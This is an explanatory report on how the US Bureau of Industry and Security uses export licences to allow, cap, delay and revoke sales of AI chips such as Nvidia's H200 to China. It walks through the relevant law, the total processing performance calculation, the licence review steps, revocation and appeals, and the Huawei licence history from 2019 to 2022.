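# How the US Commerce Department uses export licences to set, limit and withdraw AI chip sales

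## Export licences and how they can limit sales

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for advanced AI chips. Since 2022 it has required them for sales of the most powerful chips to China. BIS can refuse an application or approve it for a stated number of chips, and it can later withdraw permission for chips the seller has not yet shipped. Licensing therefore gives the US government some control over how many chips a country buys, as well as which ones.

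### Why the number of chips matters

AI chips are processors that do very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Companies use them to train AI models, by adjusting each model's internal numbers (its parameters) using large amounts of data, and then to run the trained models for users. The H200, a chip from the US company Nvidia that dominated the licensing disputes of 2026, is used for both.

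A single H200, with 141 gigabytes of memory, is of little use for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so an operator needs eight H200s just to hold it. Training takes many more, and NVIDIA sells the H100, the H200's predecessor, for data centres that link the chips into large clusters. A country's computing power is roughly the number of its chips times the performance of each. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity, networking and programming effort.

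The effect of chip exports on the US lead over China in AI computing power depends partly on how many chips are sold. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have a 21- to 49-fold advantage in AI computing power produced in 2026. Unrestricted exports of the H200, one of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, would reduce that advantage to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold, depending on how many H200s China would buy and how widely developers adopt a 4-bit number format. IFP wrote as a critic of the sales, and it assumed that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, would fall well short of domestic demand. If Chinese output were higher, the US lead would be smaller whether or not Nvidia sold anything.

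### The statute and the regulations

BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defence authorisation act. According to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened the way for H200 licences, ECRA authorises controls on exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. It also authorises a list of controlled items and licence requirements for them. BIS can change its rules under ECRA without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments, and the H200 rule took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it was published.

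BIS administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are older than ECRA. The EAR can cover a product made abroad if it is the direct product of US technology or software. This matters for chips because Nvidia has its processors manufactured in Taiwan.

### From the item to the decision

According to BIS's *Part 732*, which guides exporters through the rest of the EAR, an exporter's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. BIS's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) presents the same questions as a one-page flow chart. The sale of H200s to a Chinese cloud company can illustrate the process.

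The seller first looks for the chip on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items. Many ordinary goods are not on the list, and sellers can usually export them without a licence. Powerful AI chips are listed under entry 3A090, which BIS printed in full in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The H200 falls in the entry's top tier.

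A **licence requirement** is a rule that nobody may export an item to a given place, user or use without BIS approval. For most listed items, the exporter consults a country chart, where an "X" beside the destination means a licence is needed. Entry 3A090 names its destinations directly, and BIS wrote "worldwide" for the top tier. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, by Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Covington & Burling, explains that the administration announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the worldwide requirement. It kept enforcing the requirement for China and certain other groups of countries.

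The buyer's ownership can also trigger the licence requirement. In 2026, BIS reaffirmed that a seller needs a licence to supply these chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*). The rule therefore applies to a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia. Separate prohibitions cover military uses, weapons programmes and blacklisted recipients, and can extend even to goods that are not on the control list.

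A seller who needs a licence then checks for a **licence exception**, a standing permission in the EAR to export a controlled item without applying. Entry 3A090 includes one for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which could cover a gaming card but not an H200. Exceptions can also limit volume. In its January 2025 rule, BIS created one for small orders, capped at 26.9 million units of processing performance a year, or about 1,700 H200s, but it soon declined to enforce the rule's new requirements.

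If no exception fits, the seller applies for a licence, and BIS judges the application under a **review policy**, its stated approach to that class of sale. Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS starts from refusal but can still legally approve the sale if the applicant gives it a reason to. Under *case-by-case review*, BIS has no default answer and weighs the item, the recipient, the use and the risks in each application. The EAR also contain presumptions of approval, such as the one for chip sales to a list of close allies in the April 2026 text of BIS's *Part 742*.

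The choice of review policy affects sales even before officials review an application. When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

Under *Part 750*, BIS's rules for handling licence applications, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, and a dispute can pass through three interagency bodies before reaching the President. The regulations set a limit of 90 days for resolving an application or referring it to the President, but this excludes time BIS spends negotiating conditions with the applicant, checking the recipient or seeking assurances from a foreign government. No sales can take place until the review ends, so a long review blocks sales even if the application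 is never refused.

### Total processing performance

To decide which chips belong in entry 3A090, BIS needs a measure of computing power that works across designs. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chipmakers count this as two operations in their data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, one can multiply the advertised operations per second by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Without the bit length, a chip would appear twice as powerful when its user switched from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit ones.

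The advertised figure needs one correction. NVIDIA (2023) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H200, with a footnote: "With sparsity." Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a suitable pattern, and it doubles the nominal rate. BIS counts only the dense rate, without the shortcut. NVIDIA notes on the H100's data sheet, which has the same headline number, that the rate without sparsity is half as high. That gives 1,979 trillion operations a second, and the engineer Glenn Lockwood lists the dense figure directly as 1,978.9. So:

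TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

The 16-bit rate gives nearly the same result, since 989.4 × 16 is about 15,830. At 64 bits the chip performs only 67 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of about 4,300, but the EAR use the highest result. The South China Morning Post reported that Bernstein Research also calculated 15,832 for the H200. Without halving the headline number, the result would be nearly 31,700, which would wrongly put the H200 above the ceiling of 21,000 in the January 2026 rule.

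A chip falls into the top tier of 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is also high enough. The H200's TPP is 3.3 times the higher threshold. IFP describes the H100 and H200 as almost ten times over the limit, which fits the lower threshold.

TPP leaves out memory. The H100 and H200 have the same processor and so the same TPP, but the H200 runs one large language model 1.9 times as fast in Nvidia's benchmark because its memory is larger and faster. BIS included a separate limit on memory bandwidth in its January 2026 rule.

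TPP also measures volume, because it can be added up across chips. Applicants must state the total TPP for each item they want to export, according to the copy of the EAR on CustomsMobile. An order for 10,000 H200s comes to about 158 million TPP.

### Three regimes and the smallest limit

A government that wants to influence foreign purchases of AI chips can choose among three broad arrangements, which differ in who decides the volume.

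| Regime | Legal position | Who decides the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | BIS requires a licence and refuses applications | The US government, which sets it at zero |
| Licensed sale | BIS requires a licence and grants some, up to a stated quantity | BIS sets a ceiling; seller, buyer and the buyer's government decide how much of it to use |
| Liberalisation | BIS requires no licence | Buyers and sellers, within what the buyer's government allows |

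The US uses the same licence requirement to ban chip sales and to allow them under licence. BIS can switch between the two by changing its review policy, or just by deciding applications differently. Liberalisation goes further by removing the requirement. Global Trade Alert's *BIS eases license review policy for certain advanced computing exports to China* (2026) labels the January 2026 rule "liberalising" but records that the licensing requirement remains in force. Under the table's definitions, the rule replaced a ban with licensed sales. In a press release, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler described the result as sales "under controlled conditions".

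A licence permits exports; it does not oblige anyone to make, sell or buy a chip. Over any period, then, lawful shipments obey a simple inequality:

chips shipped ≤ the smallest of (licensed quantity, seller's supply, demand that the buyer's government lets in)

An export licence limits sales only when it allows fewer chips than the seller can deliver, Chinese buyers want and the Chinese government admits. Suppose, with invented figures, that BIS licenses 100,000 chips, the seller can deliver 60,000, and Chinese buyers want 80,000 but their government admits only 30,000. At most 30,000 chips will ship. If BIS halves the licensed quantity to 50,000, that maximum stays the same. If BIS cuts it to 20,000, it prevents the sale of up to 10,000 chips.

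Licensed quantity has to be compared with demand buyer by buyer, because a licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. If two buyers each have a licence for 10,000 chips, but one wants 4,000 and the other wants 16,000, licensed quantity and demand both total 20,000. Only 14,000 chips can ship, however, because the second buyer cannot use the first buyer's leftover allowance. Total approvals therefore overstate the sales that licences allow when some buyers are licensed for more chips than they want and others for fewer.

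Early reporting on the H200 suggests that factors outside BIS's control can tightly limit sales. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Reuters figure of 600,000 H200s in Nvidia's inventory at the end of December 2025. If BIS had licensed a million then, Nvidia could have supplied only 600,000 until it made more. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put unconstrained demand at $40–50 billion and expected supply bottlenecks to determine how much of it sellers could meet. New production also competes with other orders. IFP estimated that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, on the strict assumption that the supply of the memory both chips need cannot grow at all.

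Flanagan and colleagues cited reports that the Chinese government told companies it would not approve H200 imports, with exceptions such as research institutions. They wrote that if this policy lasted, Chinese regulators might block many of the sales that BIS licensed.

The three limits also affect one another. A manufacturer that fears losing its licence may not reserve factory capacity for the orders, which reduces supply. Testing requirements and payments to the US government make each chip more expensive and can reduce demand even when the licence allows a large quantity. Licensing can therefore hold down sales even when the licensed quantity is not the smallest of the three limits, and a shortfall in shipments alone is not enough to identify which limit caused it.

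## How a licence fixes a quantity and how it is withdrawn

### What the seller asks for

A licensed quantity starts as a number on the seller's application. Part 748 of the EAR, BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, requires the applicant to give each item's control-list entry, number of units, unit price and total value. The applicant must also name the purchaser, any intermediary, the company that will receive the goods (the "ultimate consignee") and the end user, if that is a different company. The application must describe what the end user will do with the goods, and BIS does not accept vague answers such as "research" or "manufacturing".

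For most goods, the applicant can request a reasonable estimate of everything it expects to ship during the life of the licence. BIS has been stricter about AI chips. In the August 2026 text of its *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, BIS told sellers to submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract, which could be conditional on approval, and said it would generally limit the licensed quantity to the number of chips on the order. A seller could not get a licence for 100,000 chips and then look for buyers. The licensed quantity reflected orders placed before the seller applied, and a buyer's plans could change while BIS was deciding.

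In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended Part 748 and formally rescinded the January 2025 rule that BIS had declined to enforce. The November rule did not amend Part 750, which governs how licences are reviewed, issued and withdrawn.

The applicant must promptly report any material change in the order or the facts, even after BIS has granted the licence and shipments have begun. BIS keeps information from applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, approves its release. Public figures for licensed chips therefore tend to come from company disclosures, officials' remarks and press reports.

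### Who reviews the application

Under Part 750, BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the review period begins when BIS registers the application in its electronic system. BIS then has nine days to ask for missing information, return the application, decide it or refer it to other departments. It considers the item, the end use, the reliability of every party to the sale and any available intelligence.

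The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review licence applications, and each can tell BIS that there are certain types it does not need to see. Energy concentrates on nuclear proliferation. Defense and State deal with controls for regional stability, the category that covers AI chips under entry 3A090.

Each department has 30 days after the referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must explain why and cite the statute and regulation that support it. If a department does not respond in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. Under Part 750, however, an application is not automatically approved when the time limit passes.

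When the departments disagree, the case goes to the interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides after considering their recommendations. According to the U.S. Code, ECRA allows the committee to decide by majority vote on a few subjects, including jet-engine technology and "emerging or foundational technology". A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The Advisory Committee and the Review Board decide by majority vote.

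| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Departments make their recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals to the Advisory Committee | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department appeals to the Review Board | 5 | 74 |
| The Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
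| A department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to exactly 90 days, the overall limit in Part 750, so the limit leaves enough time for a dispute in which the departments use every appeal and all the time allowed for each. An undisputed application should take only about 39 days, excluding the periods that BIS does not count.

Only the departments can take a dispute to a higher body, though the applicant can present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must request a department's appeal to the Advisory Committee, and the head of the department must sign any appeal to the Review Board. Because appeals need such senior support, a department that cares only mildly about a sale may let an unwelcome decision stand.

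Congress gave BIS a shorter target in ECRA. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* and the sections that follow it contain a non-binding "sense of Congress" that BIS should make its best efforts to process applications within 30 days. ECRA also bars BIS from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering an application, and requires its procedure to provide for denying any export that would significantly harm the US defence industrial base.

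### What BIS can decide

BIS can approve or deny an application in full or in part, or return it without action. If a seller asks to export 50,000 chips, BIS could approve 20,000 and refuse the rest. An applicant who has no use for a partial approval can ask BIS to approve or deny the application as a whole. BIS can also attach conditions to an approval.

Licence conditions can restrict what happens to the chips after delivery. The company that holds the licence must tell the buyer and other parties in writing about the conditions that apply to them. If the licence requires it, the company must also get written acknowledgments.

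BIS returns an application without action, rather than denying it, when it cannot correct an important deficiency or when the sale needs no licence. The seller can reapply, but BIS treats the resubmission as a new application and restarts the 90 days. That delay can hurt a seller with a delivery date as much as a denial would.

Before denying an application, BIS sends the applicant a letter stating its intention, the legal basis and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, its specific reasons. BIS must also list any changes that would lead it to reconsider. A smaller quantity could be one of them, so the letter can start a negotiation over volume. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the applicant by the 45th day that it has changed its decision, the denial becomes final without further notice.

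### Units, dollars and expiry

Under section 750.7 of the EAR, BIS approves commodities (physical goods) with "a quantity and dollar value limit", and the seller must stay within both. These limits do not apply to software or technology.

An older version of the section referred to a quantity *or* dollar value limit, so BIS could license goods by value alone, and the total value was then the only limit on the quantity. Suppose BIS licenses 10,000 chips at $25,000 each, for a total of $250 million. If only the value counted, a seller that cut its price to $20,000 could ship 12,500 chips. With both limits in force, it can still ship only 10,000.

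Under the shipping tolerance in section 750.11 of the EAR, the total value of shipments may exceed the amount on the licence by up to 10%, unless the licence sets a different tolerance. In the example, the seller could ship goods worth $275 million, so it could raise its price to $27,500 and still deliver all 10,000 chips. At $30,000 each, it would reach the value limit after 9,166 chips. Some price increases, such as those caused by higher transport costs or currency movements, do not require BIS's approval. The EAR allow no tolerance on the number of units, so once the seller has shipped the full quantity, it cannot ship more chips under the licence, even if the total value is below the limit.

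A seller needs a new decision from BIS to ship more units than its licence allows. Under Part 750, a licensee can make minor changes without asking, such as lowering the price or using the buyer's new address in the same country, but it cannot increase the quantity. The seller must apply for a replacement licence, which modifies the original, or for a separate licence covering a further sale. It can file the new application while the existing licence is still valid, so that shipments do not have to stop. It cannot submit two applications for the same proposed transaction at once.

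A licence now generally lasts four years. Outdated copies of the regulations still give the earlier period of 24 months. BIS can set a different period when it issues the licence. It can also extend the licence, without changing the quantity, if, for example, production takes too long for the seller to deliver in time.

For computers that need a licence for China, BIS generally requires a PRC End-User Statement, a document that helps it evaluate the foreign party. The seller may apply for the licence before it has the statement, but even with an approved licence it may not ship the computers until it has a copy.

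The exporter enters the licence number in the electronic export filing for each shipment made under the licence. The licensee must also keep the licence and a complete record of shipments, whether or not it uses the full allowance. The **unshipped balance** is the licensed quantity minus the units already exported, which is the number of chips the seller may still send. Any unshipped balance expires with the licence.

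### Suspension and revocation

A four-year licence can outlast the policy under which BIS granted it. ECRA therefore includes the power to suspend or revoke licences, and the clause in the U.S. Code lists no grounds that BIS must establish first.

Section 750.8 of the EAR lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke any export licence, "in whole or in part, without notice". A revision can reduce the number of units without ending the licence. A suspension stops shipments temporarily, and a revocation ends the licence permanently. Because BIS need not give warning, the licensee may have no chance to ship its remaining chips before the decision takes effect.

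Until March 2011, the section provided for withdrawal "whenever it is known that the EAR have been violated" or that a violation was about to occur. BIS's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) deleted this condition. BIS explained that its power also covered lawful, licensed exports in which the United States might later have an interest, "including a foreign policy interest". It also wanted the section to match its rule on licence exceptions, which had no such condition.

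BIS described the amendment as a clarification, but its practical effect was larger than that. Read literally, the old sentence allowed BIS to withdraw a licence only over an actual or expected violation, so a company that had followed every rule could have argued that BIS had no ground for revoking its licence. The new text removed that argument. A licensee can now lose its licence because US policy towards the buyer has changed, which is the background to the later revocations of licences for sales to Huawei. BIS did not invite public comments on the amendment because, it said, the change involved a military and foreign affairs function.

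Revocation is also easier to justify than some of BIS's other emergency powers. BIS's *Protective administrative measures* lists it beside the temporary denial order, which suspends a person's export privileges. BIS can issue that order only when it is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation, but the regulations set no such test for revoking a licence.

BIS can stop a shipment at any stage of the export. If the goods are on their way, BIS can order the carrier to return them or unload them at any port of call. Section 750.8 contains no procedure for recovering goods from a buyer that has received them.

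Revocation leaves earlier shipments lawful, but if the applicant misrepresented or concealed a material fact, the licence counts as void from the day BIS issued it. Earlier shipments then had no valid licence, and the exporter may face penalties for them.

### An invented example with 75,000 chips

The following case is invented, although some real licences for AI chips were the same size. BIS licenses the sale of 75,000 H200s to one Chinese company. The seller delivers 35,000 of them, and BIS then revokes the licence. The unshipped balance is:

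75,000 − 35,000 = 40,000 chips

The government blocks delivery of the remaining 40,000 chips but recovers none of the 35,000 already delivered. At about 15,832 TPP per chip, the buyer keeps about 554 million TPP and loses permission to import another 633 million.

The number of chips a revocation stops depends on its timing. If the seller delivers 5,000 chips a month, it takes seven months to deliver 35,000. If BIS had revoked the licence after three months, it would have stopped 60,000 chips, but after 15 months it would have stopped none. A buyer that expects a revocation therefore has a reason to ask for early delivery, and a government that wants to remain able to stop sales has a reason to license smaller quantities at a time.

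BIS could also order the return of chips still in transit when it acted. If it recalled 5,000 of the 35,000 chips this way, the buyer would have only 30,000.

BIS could also choose a milder measure. If it cut the licence from 75,000 chips to 50,000, the seller could ship only 15,000 more. If it suspended the licence, it would block all 40,000 unshipped chips until it lifted the suspension or the licence expired.

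Revoking one licence can prevent, at most, the sale of the chips that have not yet shipped. The seller may lose fewer than 40,000 sales. If the buyer wanted only 50,000 chips in total and 35,000 had already shipped, the revocation would prevent the sale of 15,000. The buyer may still find another licensed seller or use chips made in China.

The US government can keep some influence over chips after delivery through the licence's conditions. Under section 750.7, those conditions stop binding the buyer once the same goods qualify for a licence exception or can be exported without a licence. Loosening the controls in either way would therefore release earlier buyers from the conditions they had accepted, as well as removing the limit on future sales. The EAR would still apply to any re-export of the chips, and the change would not excuse earlier violations.

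### Appeals and the courts

A company that loses a licence has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary. Part 756, BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, gives this right to anyone directly harmed by an administrative action. The company must explain in writing why BIS should reverse or change the decision. It can also request an informal hearing, but the Under Secretary may refuse.

These appeals offer limited protection because they stay inside the agency. The Under Secretary, who hears them, heads the bureau that made the decision, although the regulations allow another BIS official to hear the case instead. The official must give written reasons and decide within "a reasonable time", which has no fixed number of days, and the decision is final.

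A revocation remains in force during an appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay, an order that pauses it. In the invented example, the seller would normally have to hold the 40,000 chips until the appeal was decided or sell them elsewhere. Even a successful appeal might come too late if the buyer had found another supplier.

A company that loses its licence has less recourse to the courts than in most disputes with US agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. ECRA exempts functions carried out under it from most of the APA, with narrow exceptions, according to the U.S. Code. The exemption covers the APA's chapter on judicial review, including the section under which courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions, so a company cannot use that section to argue that BIS revoked its licence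 without a good reason.

The exemption also removes a safeguard for licence holders. Under section 558 of the APA, an agency must usually give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply with the law before revoking a licence. ECRA exempts export licensing from that section, so BIS can revoke an export licence without notice.

ECRA's exemption does not mention constitutional claims, or claims that BIS acted entirely outside its statutory powers. A company might still bring such a claim, but it would need to show more than poor judgement. It might also have to argue without seeing the government's main evidence, because BIS can submit classified information privately to the judge when a decision rests on it.

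### Other ways to stop a sale

BIS can stop sales without revoking a licence, and the choice of method determines which sellers and buyers it affects.

Changing the **review policy** affects applications that BIS has yet to decide. When BIS eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026, it made approvals more likely but did not license any chips. Tightening the policy would make new approvals less likely but leave existing licences in force. In the 75,000-chip example, the seller could still ship its remaining 40,000 unless BIS also withdrew the licence. A country can therefore keep receiving chips for years after BIS starts refusing new applications.

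An **is-informed letter** creates a licence requirement for sales that previously needed no licence. ECRA allows BIS to impose such a requirement by changing its regulations or "individually by specific notice". BIS used this power in April 2025 for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A letter can cut a company's lawful sales of a product to zero until BIS grants a licence. It binds only the company that receives it, so BIS must write to competitors separately or change the rules for everyone.

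**Listing a buyer** means adding it to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and other parties to which exporters need a licence to send specified goods. Listing can restrict the buyer's purchases from every seller subject to the EAR, whereas revoking a licence stops only the sales under that licence. The buyer can ask BIS to remove it from the list, but if BIS refuses, the buyer cannot use the Part 756 appeal procedure.

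BIS can also leave an application undecided, which blocks the sale without giving the seller a denial to appeal. Delays can result from staff shortages as well as policy. The US law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that BIS processed applications more slowly on average between the start of 2025 and June 2026. The firm cited staff turnover and a long government shutdown among the causes.

A long wait can lose the sale if the buyer has another supplier. In August 2026, the US-China Business Council, which represents US companies, published a survey of its members on delays in export licensing. Many reported long waits, and 82% of those affected said that a Chinese or other non-US supplier was ready to take the order, according to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. These companies have an interest in faster approvals and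 sell many products besides AI chips, so the figure is weak evidence about the chip market. Applicants can make the same argument to BIS by attaching evidence that foreign suppliers offer comparable goods.

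## 2019 to 2024: revoked Huawei licences and the first AI chip controls

### How Huawei's suppliers came to need licences

BIS gained control over a large existing trade in May 2019, when it added Huawei, a maker of telecoms equipment and phones, to the Entity List. US companies had needed no licence for much of what they sold to Huawei. The listing required them to get one, but left the rules for other Chinese buyers unchanged.

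Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide which companies go on the Entity List. To add a company, they need a majority vote and "reasonable cause to believe" that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) bases Huawei's listing on a 13-count US indictment that accused the company of violating sanctions on Iran, among other offences. It also lists 68 of Huawei's affiliates, so that Huawei could not buy through them.

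The licence requirement covered every item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. But BIS also issued a temporary general licence that let companies continue some dealings with Huawei without applying for individual licences. It extended the general licence twice that year, the second time to 16 February 2020 (BIS, 2019).

Huawei could still buy chips made abroad, so BIS (2020) extended the licence requirement that May to some foreign-made products that depended on US technology. BIS widened it again in August. It also began to treat products differently by capability. It would probably refuse licences for products that could support 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks, and would decide case by case on less advanced ones. Most of the later licences were for these less advanced products.

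### Licences worth more than the sales

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but Congress obtained and released some totals for Huawei. BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, according to *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods* (2021), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. Reuters had earlier reported $87 billion in approvals during the first Trump administration. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added.

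Later disclosures covered all Chinese companies on the Entity List. A report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority (2024) gave a figure for early 2022, and BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) gave six-year totals.

| Period | Buyers or other parties | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 to January 2021 | Huawei | $87 billion | No figure published |
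| November 2020 to April 2021 | Huawei | 113 licences, $61 billion | 2 denied, 48 returned without action |
| January to March 2022 | All listed Chinese parties | More than $23 billion | 8% of applications denied |
| 2018 to 2023 | All listed Chinese parties | 2,641 licences, $335 billion | 1,293 applications or licences, $545 billion, denied, revoked or returned |

The breakdown of Huawei refusals comes from Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). BIS added SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to the Entity List in December 2020.

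These dollar values are much larger than actual sales, partly because applicants estimated everything they might ship over a licence's four years. Even if suppliers had used every licence in full, the $61 billion would have averaged about $15 billion a year. The Reuters article *Trump admin slams China's Huawei, halting shipments from Intel, others* cites industry experts who said that applicants typically estimated high and did not need purchase orders. Suppliers had good reason to estimate high, since they lost nothing by selling less than a licence allowed but could have to apply again if their estimate was too low.

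Companies also left many licences partly or wholly unused. The Commerce Department said in 2021 that exporters used only around half of all licences. The share of the approved value they shipped could have been higher or lower than half, because the unused licences could have been smaller or larger than average.

Some of the licensed goods were not meant for Huawei. BIS explained in its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that a seller needs a licence even if the listed company is only an intermediary. Under the rule on foreign-made products, a US company could also need a licence to sell test equipment to a foreign factory if it knew that the factory would use the equipment on products for Huawei. The full value of the equipment then counted towards licences "involving" Huawei.

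The totals therefore do not show how much technology Huawei received. Members of Congress and BIS also disagreed about whether the approvals were a mistake. The House committee's majority staff objected that neither ECRA nor the EAR defines a presumption of denial, and described a case in which officials approved a sale to a listed company despite that presumption. They wanted BIS to refuse essentially every application subject to it. BIS replied that the departments had set a more complex policy for Huawei in 2019 and 2020, and that the approved goods included office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors that Huawei could buy elsewhere.

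The detailed figures partly support both sides. Of the 113 licences approved in the 2020–21 period, 80 covered items that needed a licence only because the recipient was on the list, and the other 33 covered more sensitive items. The approval rate of about 70% is weak evidence of leniency, since exporters knew the policy and tended to apply for sales they expected BIS to allow.

### January 2021: eight licences and a queue of applications

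In the last days of the first Trump administration, the Commerce Department told Huawei's suppliers that it was revoking some licences and intended to refuse many pending applications. One source told Reuters that the department had revoked eight licences held by four companies. Two sources said that Kioxia, a Japanese memory chip maker, had lost at least one. Intel was among the suppliers notified.

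In about six meetings from 4 January, senior officials from the four departments wrote detailed guidance that redefined which technologies could support 5G. They applied it to the pending applications, then revoked the eight licences to make them consistent with the new refusals. Reuters reported no violation by the companies, and under the rules described in the previous section BIS could revoke a licence without one.

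The pending applications involved far more money. About 150 of them, worth $120 billion, had stalled because the departments disagreed, and Reuters' source said the government was denying the vast majority. Applications for another $280 billion had not yet been processed.

This account is hard to reconcile with the figures BIS gave Congress, which show only two denials for Huawei between November and April. A notice of intent to deny would normally have become final within 45 days, well before the period ended. BIS may have returned some of the disputed applications without action, or reconsidered them after the change of government. But across all listed Chinese parties, BIS denied, revoked or returned $337 billion of business in 2021 and approved $222 billion.

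The companies disclosed very little. Intel declined to comment, and Kioxia said it did not discuss specific products or customers. People outside the government and the companies did not know how much remained unshipped under the eight licences, so they could not calculate how many goods the revocations had stopped.

Huawei had begun to shrink its phone business by then. It sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. As of January 2024, BIS had not put Honor on the Entity List. In 2021, Deccan Herald reported that Huawei chairman Eric Xu expected phone revenue to fall by at least $30–40 billion that year. The eight revocations can explain only part of this decline, since the August 2020 rule had already restricted Huawei's supply of advanced chips made abroad.

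Huawei also kept buying chips under licence. US suppliers could still sell it laptop processors and 4G phone chips, according to TrendForce. In August 2021, Reuters reported that BIS had approved sales of chips for video screens and sensors in cars, a business that later contributed to Huawei's recovery.

### May 2024: Intel and Qualcomm

Press reports in January 2023 suggested that BIS had stopped granting new licences for Huawei. That March, Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to BIS to ask whether this was true and whether it would also revoke existing licences (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). A four-year licence issued in late 2020 could remain valid until late 2024, so even if BIS stopped approving new licences, Huawei's suppliers could keep shipping under existing ones for well over a year.

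BIS closed part of that gap on 7 May 2024, when it revoked licences held by Intel and the US phone-chip company Qualcomm with immediate effect. In July, BIS disclosed that it had revoked eight Huawei licences since the start of the year. It did not name the suppliers or give the value of the licences.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors, described the affected goods as "consumer-related items" for a customer in China. Intel had forecast revenue of $12.5–13.5 billion for the quarter, but now expected to finish in the lower half of that range. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm doesn't expect any product revenue from Huawei beyond 2024* (2024) described this as a cut of nearly $500 million. The true reduction may have been much smaller, because even the bottom of the range was only $500 million below the midpoint.

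Qualcomm lost its licence for 4G chips and certain others, including Wi-Fi chips. In its annual report, it reported about $560 million in product revenue from Huawei for the part of its financial year before the revocation, a little over seven months (Sun 2024). That is roughly $75 million a month. Qualcomm had not expected any product revenue from Huawei after 2024, so the revocation would have cost it around $600 million in revenue over the rest of 2024 at the same pace, or less if Huawei's orders were already falling.

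Intel's notice gave no reason for the revocation. *Biden revoked 8 licenses for China's Huawei in 2024, document shows* (Alper, 2024) presented the decision as an attempt to pressure a company that was recovering. In August 2023 Huawei had released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, despite US controls on both companies. Its phone sales rose 64% year on year in the first six weeks of 2024. By the time BIS withdrew the licence, Huawei was already increasingly using its own processors in place of Qualcomm's, and the revocation gave it another reason to do so.

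### The August 2022 letters to Nvidia and AMD

Before the autumn of 2022, BIS had no general control on sales to China of graphics processing units, the chips companies use most for AI. Huawei and other listed buyers faced restrictions, but an unlisted Chinese internet company could order as many as it wanted.

On 26 August 2022, the US government imposed an immediate licence requirement on exports of Nvidia's A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). The requirement came in an is-informed letter, so it bound only Nvidia. AMD told Reuters that new requirements prevented it from shipping its MI250 chip to China, but that it believed the weaker MI100 was unaffected (*AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip*, 2022).

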